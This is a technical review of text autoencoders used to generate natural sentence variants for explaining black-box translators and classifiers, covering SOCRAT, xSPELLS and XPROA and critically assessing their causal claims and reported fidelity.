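Bowman and colleagues measured the negative log-probability of test sentences, where lower is better. An ordinary language model scored 100. The VAE scored 101, of which 99 came from reconstruction and only 2 from the KL penalty, so the latent vector held very little information. When neither model could use previous words, the VAE scored 125 and the language model 135, and the VAE's KL penalty rose to 15. The latent vector can therefore hold much more information about a sentence, but mainly when the decoder can't rely on previous words.

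A decoder that can't see the preceding words writes poorly. When Bowman and colleagues trained on novels without word dropout, random latent vectors produced stock phrases such as "thank you," he said. When they kept 75% of the words, the sentences became more varied and stayed fluent. When they kept none, the output included "i i hear some of of of". The variants are generic with too little dropout and ungrammatical with too much, which is the fault the VAE was supposed to avoid.

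Later researchers found these remedies unreliable. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), annealing normally has to be combined with word dropout or stopping training early, or the KL divergence still falls to zero once the weight reaches 1. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) tested reconstruction on short sentences from Yelp reviews using BLEU, which measures the overlap in words and phrases between two texts from 0 to 100. A standard VAE scored close to 0, and the best score with word dropout was 12.8.

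A simpler option, called a β-VAE, is to keep the weight on the penalty below 1 throughout training. Shen and colleagues used a weight of 0.15 in most of their comparisons. A lower weight improves reconstruction but brings back some of the gaps between sentences, so the decoder's output for random vectors becomes less fluent.

### Rebuilding sentences from damaged copies

Shen and colleagues propose the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), which has no KL penalty. It builds on the adversarial autoencoder, whose encoder maps each sentence to a single point. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell these points from random samples of the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. This shapes the overall distribution of latent vectors without penalising distinctive vectors for individual sentences. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to give all sentences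 similar vectors, and collapse is not a problem.

The adversarial autoencoder has a different weakness, which Shen and colleagues demonstrated with artificial data. They generated five clusters of 100 sequences, each consisting of 50 zeros and ones, and trained the model to map them to points on a plane. It reconstructed every sequence perfectly but mixed the clusters together. They proved that training does not favor an orderly arrangement if the model is sufficiently powerful, because it can reconstruct the sequences equally well from any arrangement that gives each one its own point.

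The DAAE changes the task by deleting each word with some probability, 0.3 in most of the experiments, before encoding a sentence. The decoder has to restore the full original, so it must produce the same sentence from many damaged copies. Because its output changes only gradually with the latent vector, this is easiest if the copies' vectors are close together. Similar sentences also share copies. For example, "the desserts were bland" can come from "the desserts were very bland" or "the desserts were quite bland", so the decoder has to reconstruct both from the same vector. This pulls the vectors of the two original sentences closer together. In the artificial experiment, which used random flips instead of deletions, the clusters came out separate.

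The DAAE learns to repair the same kind of broken text that makes deletion-based explanations unreliable. The black box, however, receives only the decoder's complete sentences.

To test the arrangement on Yelp reviews, Shen and colleagues found each sentence's ten closest neighbours by edit distance, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. The DAAE placed about 1.5 to 2 times as many of these neighbours nearby in the latent space as the adversarial autoencoder did. For a sentence that praised a waitress as attentive and personable, the DAAE's five nearest sentences all praised staff, while the adversarial autoencoder's five included a complaint about a bland sandwich. At any given level of reconstruction, the DAAE also generated more fluent sentences than the β-VAE and the other autoencoders compared.

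Moving through this space can change a sentence's meaning in a controlled way. Shen and colleagues subtracted the average vector of 100 negative sentences from that of 100 positive ones and added the difference to the vectors of other sentences. The denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE) turned "The food is entirely tasteless and slimy" into "the food is tremendous and fresh", while the adversarial autoencoder returned the sentence unchanged. When the difference was multiplied by 1.5, the DAAE reversed the sentiment of 73.6% of test sentences, against 25.1% for the adversarial autoencoder. But its outputs had a BLEU score of only 18.2 against the originals, which means that much else in the sentences changed too.

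A DAAE encoder returns no spread, so whoever generates the variants must decide how far to move from a sentence's encoding. Cai and colleagues chose a DAAE for their explanations because the KL penalty weakens a VAE's reconstruction. They move along lines between the encodings of sentences instead of adding random noise.

### Adding pretrained language models

The autoencoders described so far were small networks trained from scratch. In *Optimus*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) instead combined two pretrained models, with BERT as the encoder and OpenAI's GPT-2 as the decoder, and trained the combination on about 2 million sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 had no input for a latent vector, so they supplied the vector both as an extra memory that every layer can attend to and as an addition to each word's embedding.

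Li and colleagues repeated the annealing cycle ten times. Each cycle spent half its length without a penalty, raised the weight from 0 to 1 over the next quarter and held it there for the last. They also set a threshold $\lambda$ for each dimension:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \max\bigl[\lambda,\ \mathrm{KL}_i\bigr]$$

Once the divergence of a dimension falls below $\lambda$, reducing it further toward zero brings no benefit in training. On Yelp reviews with $\lambda = 0.5$, the total divergence was 15.09 nats over 32 active dimensions, an average of 0.47 nats per dimension.

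The table compares Optimus with earlier VAEs on the same reviews. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Mutual information measures how much information the latent vector contains about the sentence.

| Model | Perplexity | Mutual information | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| small VAE, annealed once | 40.39 | 0.13 | 1 |
| small VAE with threshold | 47.97 | 7.89 | 32 |
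| Optimus with threshold 0.5 | 22.79 | 7.67 | 32 |
| GPT-2 without latent vector | 23.40 | – | – |

Li and colleagues credit pretraining with reducing collapse. However, the small VAE with a threshold had an equally informative latent vector, so the threshold probably caused much of the reduction. Pretraining more clearly improved fluency, since Optimus predicted text slightly better than GPT-2 while its latent vector stayed informative. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 1 increased the mutual information from 2.54 to 9.13 but worsened the perplexity from 21.99 to 24.59. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model was undertrained and could control only sentences of moderate length.

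Later variational autoencoders have used larger decoders. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the decoder and a version of the T5 language model as the encoder. *LangVAE and LangSpace* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that can combine many encoders and decoders by training only the layers that connect them. The decoder has a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the words already processed. LangVAE computes extra cache entries from the latent vector, and the decoder uses them as if they came from earlier text. For decoders with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the connecting layers are on average less than 5% of the decoder's size, and training the largest took about four and a half hours on two graphics processors.

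LangVAE made such models cheaper to build, but it did not show that larger decoders reconstruct better. Carvalho and colleagues trained all combinations on about 12,000 short explanatory sentences, with 128 latent dimensions, and measured BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Encoder | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
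| Stella | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

When the encoder also received labels for the role of each phrase, the smallest pair, BERT with GPT-2, got the best score, 0.84. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that simpler models work better with little data and a small latent space. The scores may be too favourable, because the 200 test sentences included some from the training set.

Posterior collapse remains a concern. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) calls it a well-known challenge, and some latent dimensions of the model in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* collapsed. But accurate reconstruction and a smooth latent space now seem compatible. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses a VAE in a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually turning random noise into latent vectors and then decoding them. The VAE reconstructs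 text almost perfectly from clean vectors. Its accuracy declines gradually as noise increases and is about 0.92 under moderate noise.

This robustness both helps and hinders explanations. If a decoder restores the original text from a slightly altered vector, small alterations produce no variants, and getting variants requires more noise. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a model trained for the same robustness without a learned spread. Its encoder returns a single point, and training adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise before decoding.

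Newer autoencoders also handle longer texts. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) tests reconstruction on texts of up to 4,000 characters and represents each text by many latent vectors, for example 64 or 256, instead of one. In one demonstration, the model encoded one sentence about a tabby cat resting beside a cup of tea and a novel, and another about a golden retriever beside coffee and a newspaper. It then decoded the point halfway between the two encodings into a fluent sentence of the same length about "a tired golden cat" with coffee and a novel.

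## How are these variants used to explain a translation?

A translation needs a more detailed explanation than a classification because its output is a whole sentence, and each word in it may depend on different source words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed SOCRAT (Structured-Output Causal Rationalizer) for such outputs. It estimates how strongly each source word influences each output word, then groups strongly linked words. If a system translates "his class" into German as "seine Klasse", "his" should be linked to "seine" and "class" to "Klasse". There should also be a weaker link from "class" to "seine", because the ending of "seine" agrees with the grammatical gender of "Klasse".

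SOCRAT uses only the text the translator returns, so it works on commercial services that don't provide probabilities. A VAE produces variants of the source sentence, and the translator translates each one. A set of regressions then relates the words that remain in the variants to the words that remain in their translations.

### Variants that drift from the source

The VAE's encoder and decoder each had three layers of gated recurrent units, a type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The latent vectors had 400 dimensions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the VAE for 50 passes over 10 million English sentences from WMT14, a dataset for training translation systems.

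They took several steps to prevent posterior collapse. In the first pass they used neither the KL penalty nor random noise, so the network started as an ordinary autoencoder. They added noise from the second pass and the penalty from the eighth. If the model's predictions on held-out sentences worsened too much, they stopped raising the weight of the penalty, so the weight could stay below its full value, as in a β-VAE.

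SOCRAT multiplies the variance by a factor α. Because the variance is the square of the spread, raising α from 1 to 4 doubles the typical distance from the mean. The table shows some of the printed samples for "Students said they looked forward to his class", in order of increasing α.

| Variant | Original words kept (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Students said they looked forward to his history | 7 |
| Students said they looked around to his class | 7 |
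| Students said they can go to that class | 5 |
| Producers said they looked forward to his cities | 6 |
| Students said attended navigate to work as deep | 3 |
| What having they : visit to his language ? | 3 |
| What said they can miss them as too | 2 |

The full list has 15 samples. The first five keep 6.8 of the eight words on average, the next five keep 5.6 and the last five keep 3.2. The third sample, "Looked around to his class", is already ungrammatical, and an early variant of another sentence contains "making the funding is a important". At high α, the output is hardly more natural than a sentence with words deleted.

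### From surviving words to links

SOCRAT records the surviving source words of each variant in a binary mask like LIME's. "Students said they can go to that class" becomes 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1, with zeros for "looked", "forward" and "his". SOCRAT also records which words of the original translation appear in the variant's translation. It then fits one logistic regression per output word:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_i \theta_{ij}\,\phi_i(\tilde{x})\right)}$$

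Here $\tilde{x}$ is the variant, $\tilde{y}$ is its translation, and $\phi_i(\tilde{x})$ is the mask's entry for source word $i$. The coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ measures the link between source word $i$ and output word $j$. A coefficient of 2 means keeping the source word multiplies the odds of getting the output word by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The same variants are used for every output word, so 100 variants require 100 translations however long the sentence is.

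The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior assumption about the coefficients and returns a range of plausible values for each one. The range is wide when the variants provide little evidence. Among the 15 printed samples, "class" disappears eight times but "they" only once, so these samples would show very little about the influence of "they". LIME deletes every word about equally often, whereas a VAE's decoder may keep some words in nearly every variant.

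SOCRAT also records the translations coarsely. German has two common words for students, "Studenten" and "Schüler". If the translator switches from one to the other, SOCRAT treats the original word as lost, just as it would if the translation no longer mentioned students.

### Cutting the graph into groups

A ten-word sentence with a ten-word translation has 100 coefficients, too many to read comfortably. SOCRAT treats them as weighted links in a graph, with source words on one side and output words on the other. It divides the graph into a chosen number of groups, minimizing the total weight of the links it cuts. Limits on group size prevent it from putting nearly everything into one group.

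To allow for uncertain coefficients, SOCRAT uses a method that Fan and colleagues published in 2012. With $w_{ij}$ for the estimated weight of a link and $\hat{w}_{ij}$ for the amount by which the true weight might exceed it, the method minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,y_{ij} + \max_{|S| \le \Gamma} \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \hat{w}_{ij}\,y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words end up in different groups and 0 otherwise. The second term assumes that up to $\Gamma$ of the links are as strong as their ranges allow, and picks the set $S$ of links that raises the cost most.

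Suppose one division cuts links with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and another cuts links with weights of 0.5 and 0.7. The first has the lower total, 1.0 compared with 1.2. But if the 0.6 could really be 1.6, while neither weight in the second division could be more than 0.2 too low, the totals for $\Gamma = 1$ become 2.0 and 1.4, so SOCRAT selects the second division.

Finding the best division can take a very long time for large graphs, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accepted solutions within a looser margin of the optimum. This shortened the search by orders of magnitude and barely changed the groups.

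Grouping makes the explanation easier to read but hides some real influences. If "his" and "seine" form one group and "class" and "Klasse" another, the explanation no longer shows that the German noun determines the ending of "seine".

### Testing SOCRAT on pronunciations, translators and a chatbot

In the main quantitative test, the black box was a pronunciation dictionary rather than a translator. The dictionary returns the sounds of an English word, and SOCRAT had to work out which letters produce which sounds. The variants were real words within a small edit distance of the original, not outputs of the VAE. For example, "towels" and "vowels" each differ from "bowels" by one letter, and their pronunciations show that the first letter determines the first sound. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared SOCRAT's links between letters and sounds with reference alignments, and the errors fell as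 the number of variants grew.

This test supports the regression and the grouping, but it provides no evidence about the VAE. It is also easier than translation because letters and sounds come in nearly the same order, each sound depends mostly on one or two letters, and the dictionary contains every variant.

For translation from English to German, the black boxes were Microsoft's Azure service, a neural network trained with the OpenNMT software, and a native German speaker. The speaker translated the variants without any context and was told to translate word for word wherever a sentence was not directly translatable. This instruction was probably unavoidable with sources such as "What having they : visit to his language ?", but it encourages the word-to-word links that SOCRAT then reports. The links therefore reflect the instruction as well as how the person normally translates.

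These explanations had no reference answers, so readers have to judge the heat maps of links by eye. For the OpenNMT system, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also compared SOCRAT's links with the network's attention weights, which determine how much the network uses each source word when it generates an output word.

They next examined a deliberately weak dialogue system trained on about 14 million exchanges from film subtitles. Most of its replies were short and repetitive, but a few seemed to show that it had understood the question. In SOCRAT's explanation of one such reply, only "What" and "you" had much influence on the output. The system had probably memorised a stock response to a type of question, and its replies to altered questions supported this.

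This diagnosis is useful, but the VAE was trained on WMT14 sentences, not film dialogue. A variant that would sound natural in a news report may therefore be out of distribution for a system trained on subtitles.

### A planted bias and a real one

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested whether SOCRAT could find a bias they had planted. French has two words for "you", the informal "tu" and the formal "vous". They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs with informal French and put "However" at the start of each English sentence. They then trained a translator on these pairs mixed with about a million others without "however".

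The translator used "Tu peux penser" in its translation of "However, you might think this is good", which looks unremarkable to anyone who doesn't know about the training data. SOCRAT found a strong link between "However" and the informal French words. This is the best evidence that SOCRAT can expose a fault in a translator, because the expected answer was known in advance. But the demonstration used selected sentences, so it doesn't show how often SOCRAT would miss such a bias or report one that isn't there.

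The last experiment tested Azure's English-to-French translations for bias. The English word "dancer" does not specify gender, but French requires a choice between "danseur" for a man and "danseuse" for a woman. Azure used the feminine form for a charming dancer and the masculine form for a talented one. SOCRAT's links pointed to the adjective as the source of the difference.

The two sentences differ only in the adjective, so comparing their translations already shows that the adjective affects the gender. SOCRAT is more useful before anyone has thought to make this comparison, because it can suggest which word to change.

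Researchers have continued to use attributions to study gender in translation. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) notes that earlier studies focused on binary gender and on source words such as pronouns, and extends the approach to translations that avoid marking gender. In speech translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that "I" was the word that most often explained the choice of gender. Since the speaker's voice carries information about gender that the written word lacks, a method that only records whether "I" is present could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of the voice.

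### Are the links causal?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the linked words as causally related. If a translator always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between the translations of two variants must come from a difference between the variants. But variants usually differ in several words, and the regression has to estimate which of them changed the translation.

Consider an invented translator that writes "freuten", the main verb in the German for "looked forward to", whenever the source contains "forward". The word "looked" has no effect. Suppose the VAE produces 100 variants, of which 50 keep both words and 50 replace both. The regression's predictions then depend only on the sum of the two coefficients:

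| Coefficient of "looked" | Coefficient of "forward" | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

All three rows fit the data equally well, although only the first describes the translator. A Bayesian regression usually assumes in advance that coefficients follow a bell curve around zero, which favours coefficients with a small sum of squares. The result is therefore the middle row, where "looked" gets half the credit. More variants of the same kind would not help. The range around each coefficient would stay wide, a sign of uncertainty, but the graph would still show two equally strong links.

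Variants that keep only one of the two words would correct the error. If a variant keeps "looked" but drops "forward", and "freuten" disappears from the translation, the credit shifts to "forward". Such variants may be rare. Of the 15 printed samples, six keep both words, six keep neither, three keep only "looked", and none keeps only "forward". A generator that lets the user choose which word to replace could produce the missing cases.

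The regression also ignores the words that the VAE puts in. Suppose the feminine "danseuse" appears in 95% of the translations whose source keeps "charming". If the VAE tends to replace "charming" with words like "lovely", the feminine form might still appear in 80% of the other translations. A regression on this word alone, with a constant term, would give it a coefficient of

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 2.94 - 1.39 = 1.56$$

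after rounding. If the VAE prefers words like "strong" and the share falls to 20%, the coefficient is 2.94 + 1.39 = 4.33. The translator is the same in both cases. The coefficient measures the effect of "charming" compared with whatever the VAE happens to write instead, and the explanation doesn't show what that was.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, criticise the causal claim. They call SOCRAT a generalisation of LIME and object that regression finds correlations, which can differ greatly from causal effects. Regression estimates $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]$, the average output in cases where feature $i$ has a certain value. A causal effect depends on $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i)]$, the average output when an experimenter sets the feature to that value. The two can differ when something else influences both the feature and the output.

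This objection applies much better to SOCRAT with a VAE than to LIME. LIME's random masks fully determine the text that the black box receives, so no hidden factor can affect both the mask and the output. With a VAE, the latent vector determines both which words survive and which new words appear. One printed variant is "You felt they looked forward to that class". If variants that lose "Students" often begin with "You", the regression will attribute any effect of "You" to the loss of "Students".

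Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead estimate the average output when one input is fixed and the others vary. Their calculation uses the network's derivatives, so it cannot explain a translator available only through an API. It also assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. They point out that this assumption fails when a network uses its own earlier outputs as inputs, which is how most neural translators produce a sentence.

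This feedback also affects what SOCRAT's links mean. Once a translator has written "danseuse", the French adjective must take its feminine form, "charmante". A link from the English adjective to the ending of "charmante" may therefore reflect a direct influence or one that passes through "danseuse". SOCRAT changes only the source sentence, so it measures both influences together. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) uses access to the network's embeddings to separate them. It adds noise to either the source words or the words already translated, keeps the other set fixed, and measures how much the probability of the next word varies.

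### Attention as a standard of comparison

A resemblance between SOCRAT's links and attention weights would be good evidence only if attention explained translations well. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by changing important features of a trained network's attention. On German–English data, the altered versions still produced 68% of the function words, such as articles and prepositions, and 21% of the content words. Many function words evidently did not depend on the original pattern of attention. Content words seem to depend on it more.

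Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with three other methods. They trained a new model to predict the translator's next word from only the words that a method ranked highest. Good explanations should make this prediction easy, which means a low perplexity. In one comparison for a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the results were:

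| Explanation method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| prediction difference | 5.5 |
| size of the gradient | 10.7 |
| attention | 13.8 |
| gradient multiplied by the embedding | 119.5 |

Prediction difference replaces one word at a time with a zero vector, yet it clearly beat attention. Li and colleagues cite SOCRAT but did not include it in their comparison, so the results don't show whether natural variants would have done even better.

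Agreement with human word alignments is a limited test, because some output words have no counterpart in the source, and a match shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. An explanation can also be faithful without matching the alignments. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* reports that attention makes systematic errors in aligning words but still largely explains the model's predictions. The evidence on attention is therefore mixed, and a match with attention is weak support for SOCRAT.

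### What later methods changed

Later researchers kept the aim of explaining generated text but mostly dropped the VAE. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) object in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that LIME and SOCRAT take a lot of computation because they fit new models for every input they explain. Their method looks for a small set of context words that is enough for the model to predict the same next word. It starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the original prediction, until that prediction ranks first. For example, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a ruling on the death penalty.

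This search gives the model incomplete text, which brings back the problem SOCRAT's VAE was meant to solve. When GPT-2 received only the word "the" at a later position in a sentence, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Much as Hase and colleagues did with classifiers, Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on texts with randomly missing words. Their explanations of translations then matched human alignments better than those from the gradient and attention methods they tested.

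In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) argue that a method based on aligning source and target sentences doesn't suit dialogue. "Good" is a natural reply to "How are you today?", but it doesn't translate any word in the question. SOCRAT's regression, however, does not require words to be translations of each other, and its dialogue experiment found links between a question and a reply. But the regression does require the words of the original reply to reappear in other replies, which may not happen in an open-ended conversation, where many different replies are equally good.

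Tuan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the reply fixed and measuring how its probability changes when parts of the question are missing. If the probability of a word falls from 0.8 to 0.4, one version of their method records the ratio, 0.5, and the other records the difference in logarithms, −0.69. This measurement is finer than SOCRAT's, which records no change if the system still writes the word, but it requires access to probabilities. Like SOCRAT, their method describes each changed input only by which original words remain.

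*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also covers systems that return only text. Its framework, MExGen, scores how similar each new output is to the original, for instance by comparing their embeddings. A similarity score can reflect that "Schüler" and "Studenten" mean nearly the same, which SOCRAT's record of exact words cannot. But MExGen explains the output as a whole and doesn't link individual input words to individual output words. The paper describes research on perturbation-based explanations of generated text as scarce, and its survey of related work doesn't discuss SOCRAT.

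MExGen's variant of LIME changes only a few parts of the input at a time, so the perturbed texts stay close to the original. It replaces those parts with a mask token or with text from a language model. The number of perturbations grows with the number of parts, for example ten per part, which keeps the computation manageable for long documents. MExGen controls which parts change, so it can vary each one separately, and words like "looked" and "forward" need not be replaced together.

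*MeLIME* (2020) keeps a VAE as one of its generators. It restricts the random noise to between −r and r in every latent dimension, so the user can set a firm limit on how far a sample moves. For text, it offers a generator based on word2vec embeddings instead.

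## How are these variants used to explain a classification?

A classifier returns a single label, so an explanation of that label can consist of whole sentences. If it rates "the desserts were very bland" as negative and "the desserts were very good" as positive, readers can see which difference mattered. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can generate such sentences because its variants are complete texts.

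### xSPELLS: explaining a label with examples

xSPELLS returns two groups of sentences that resemble the original text. The examples get the same label as the original, and the counterexamples get a different one. Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, introduced the method. Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, extended it and tested it on more datasets.

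In the xSPELLS paper's example, a classifier labels the text "the stupid brown fox" as hate speech. xSPELLS encodes the text as a latent vector, draws 600 random latent vectors and keeps the 200 closest to the original. The decoder turns these into sentences such as "stupid red dog" and "cute red cat", and the classifier labels each one.

xSPELLS then fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the latent vectors. Each branching point compares one coordinate with a threshold, for instance whether coordinate 12 is above 0.3. A tree learns poorly when nearly all its data have the same label. If the rarer label makes up less than 40% of the neighbourhood, xSPELLS therefore adds artificial vectors by interpolating between existing ones with that label.

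The original text's vector follows one path through the tree, ending at a leaf. xSPELLS takes its examples from the five closest vectors that reach the same leaf and whose sentences have the original label. The counterexamples come from vectors that reach other leaves and whose sentences have a different label. For the fox, the examples include "stupid brown fox" and "stupid red dog", and the counterexamples include "lovely brown cat" and "cute red cat". xSPELLS also lists the five most frequent words in each group.

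Readers don't see the tree, because a rule about coordinate 12, for example, would mean nothing to them. Lampridis and colleagues hope to translate such rules into statements about text, but they call this challenging.

The design comes from ABELE, a method for explaining image classifiers that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues presented in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020). ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder and searches for neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters latent vectors and keeps the most suitable ones. It also subtracts the examples from the original image, pixel by pixel, to map the areas that matter. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applies ABELE to images of skin lesions. xSPELLS can provide only word counts instead of a map,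 because sentences of different lengths do not line up word for word as images do pixel for pixel.

The 2020 version of xSPELLS returned the closest counterexamples, which could be nearly identical. The 2022 version chooses a set $S$ that maximises

$$h(S) = \Bigl|\bigcup_{a \in S} N_5(a)\Bigr| - \lambda \sum_{a \in S} d(a, z)$$

where $N_5(a)$ contains the five candidates nearest to $a$, including $a$ itself, and $d(a,z)$ is the distance from $a$ to the original text's vector $z$. The first term rewards sets that represent many different candidates, and the second penalises distance. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 divided by twice the distance of the closest candidate.

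Suppose the closest candidate is at distance 1, which makes $\lambda$ 0.5, and xSPELLS has already chosen that candidate. A near-duplicate at distance 1.1 shares four of its five neighbours with that candidate, so adding it raises $h$ by 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. A candidate at distance 2 with five new neighbours raises $h$ by 5 − 1 = 4, so it is the better choice even though it is farther away.

### What the examples show

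In 2022, Lampridis and colleagues tested xSPELLS on tweets, film reviews, YouTube comments, political statements and questions. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a small neural network. They used two autoencoders. One was Optimus, which combines BERT and GPT-2 and which they fine-tuned on each dataset. The other was a small VAE trained on the same texts xSPELLS was then used to explain. They call this the best case because it simulates an autoencoder with perfect knowledge of those texts. A similar VAE trained only on other texts reconstructed the texts to be explained much less accurately, so they used Optimus for the more realistic case.

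The neural network labelled the comment "check out this video on youtube" as spam. LIME gave "check" and "out" a score of 0.22 each. With Optimus, xSPELLS returned other comments that the network also labelled as spam, such as "check out my black dubstep video" and "yeah check out this playlist on youtube". These suggest that the network reacts to self-promotion in general, although readers have to infer this themselves. The counterexamples are harder to learn from. One of them, "the rules section shuffle 5 song videos", differs from the original in almost every word.

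Other examples have no visible connection to the text. For the film review "you can practically hear george orwell turning over", one example was "a charmer from belgium".

The results for the same review make it unclear whether xSPELLS explains the original text or its reconstruction. Lampridis and colleagues report that the random forest misclassified the review in the experiment with the small VAE, but not in the one with Optimus. The autoencoder cannot affect how a given forest labels the original text, so they may have trained separate forests. But xSPELLS sorts the neighbours by whether their labels match the reconstruction's label, so an inaccurate reconstruction could also change which label the examples illustrate.

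The lists of frequent words are a poor substitute for attributions. Cai and colleagues used xSPELLS to explain why a classifier rated "i love this story" as positive. "Love" made up 22% of the words in the examples. "Story" came next with 12%, but it also made up 15% of the words in the counterexamples, so its frequency doesn't show how much it influenced the label.

### Does the tree imitate the classifier?

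A surrogate model can only explain a black box that it imitates well. Fidelity measures how often the two agree on the neighbourhood $Z$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of texts in } Z \text{ with the same label from both}}{\text{number of texts in } Z}$$

Lampridis and colleagues report much higher fidelity for xSPELLS than for LIME, but their two papers give different results for LIME. The table compares results on the two datasets used in both papers, with xSPELLS using the small VAE.

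| Dataset and classifier | xSPELLS, 2020 | LIME, 2020 | xSPELLS, 2022 | LIME, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate speech, random forest | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| hate speech, neural network | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| film reviews, random forest | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| film reviews, neural network | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

With two possible labels, a fidelity of 0.21 is worse than guessing, since reversing every prediction of the surrogate would raise it to 0.79. The 2022 figures for LIME may be R² scores instead, though this is only a guess. LIME's software reports R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the linear model reproduces, and values from 0.2 to 0.7 would be unremarkable for it. Lampridis, State and colleagues, in *X-SPELLS-V2*, published the code of the 2022 version with their copy of LIME, so other researchers could look for the cause.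 Cai and colleagues measured a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96 for LIME in their own experiments, close to most of the 2020 figures.

The high fidelity of xSPELLS is weak evidence too, because Lampridis and colleagues measured it on the same 200 points they used to fit the tree. With the default settings they chose, the tree can keep branching until each leaf contains only one label, so it could have reproduced even random labels for the 200 sentences. LIME's fidelity is also measured on the texts it was fitted to, but a linear model with one coefficient per word has much less capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Testing the tree on 200 new neighbours would show whether it also matches the classifier on sentences it wasn't fitted to.

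Cai and colleagues measured a fidelity of exactly 1.000 for xSPELLS in all their experiments and attribute it to this property of deep trees.

Lampridis and colleagues also tested whether the examples are useful, with a simple program in place of human readers. The program received a few examples and counterexamples, found the one whose words were most similar to the original text, and used its label as the prediction. The program's predictions matched the black box more often with these sentences than with random training texts of each label, even with only one or two sentences per group. The most similar real texts with each label would have been a stronger comparison than random ones, since xSPELLS selects sentences for their closeness to the original. Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge that xSPELLS still needs a study with human readers, and that they tested it only on short texts with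 two possible labels.

### XPROA: searching between a text and its counterexamples

Choosing the nearest 200 of 600 random vectors hardly brings the neighbourhood closer to the original text. The small VAE had 500 latent dimensions. If the original and the random vectors all follow the VAE's prior, any two are typically about 31.6 apart. The nearest third average about 30.7 from the original, only 3% closer. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) argue in *XPROAX* that random sampling cannot explore such a large space efficiently, and they propose a more systematic search, which they call XPROA in their 2023 paper.

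XPROA starts from real texts. It searches a collection of 20,000 sentences for those that the black box labels differently from the original, and takes the 20 closest in latent space as landmarks. It then generates new texts by interpolation, which means decoding evenly spaced points on the line between two latent vectors $z_p$ and $z_q$:

$$z_i = z_p + \frac{i}{s+1}\,(z_q - z_p), \qquad i = 1, \dots, s$$

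With the usual setting of $s = 10$, this gives ten points. XPROA first interpolates between random pairs of landmarks to find more varied counterexamples. It then interpolates between each new counterexample and the original text. The closest counterexamples from this step become the landmarks for the next round, and the search normally ends when it finds no closer ones.

Each round gets closer to the decision boundary, where the label changes. For example, if the original text is at 0 on a line, a landmark is at 11 and the boundary is at 3.5, the ten points between the original and the landmark are at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the closest counterexample is at 4. The next round divides the stretch from 0 to 4 and finds a counterexample at 3.64. XPROA finally keeps equal numbers of the closest texts with each label, up to 400 in total. Its generator is a denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE),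 not a VAE.

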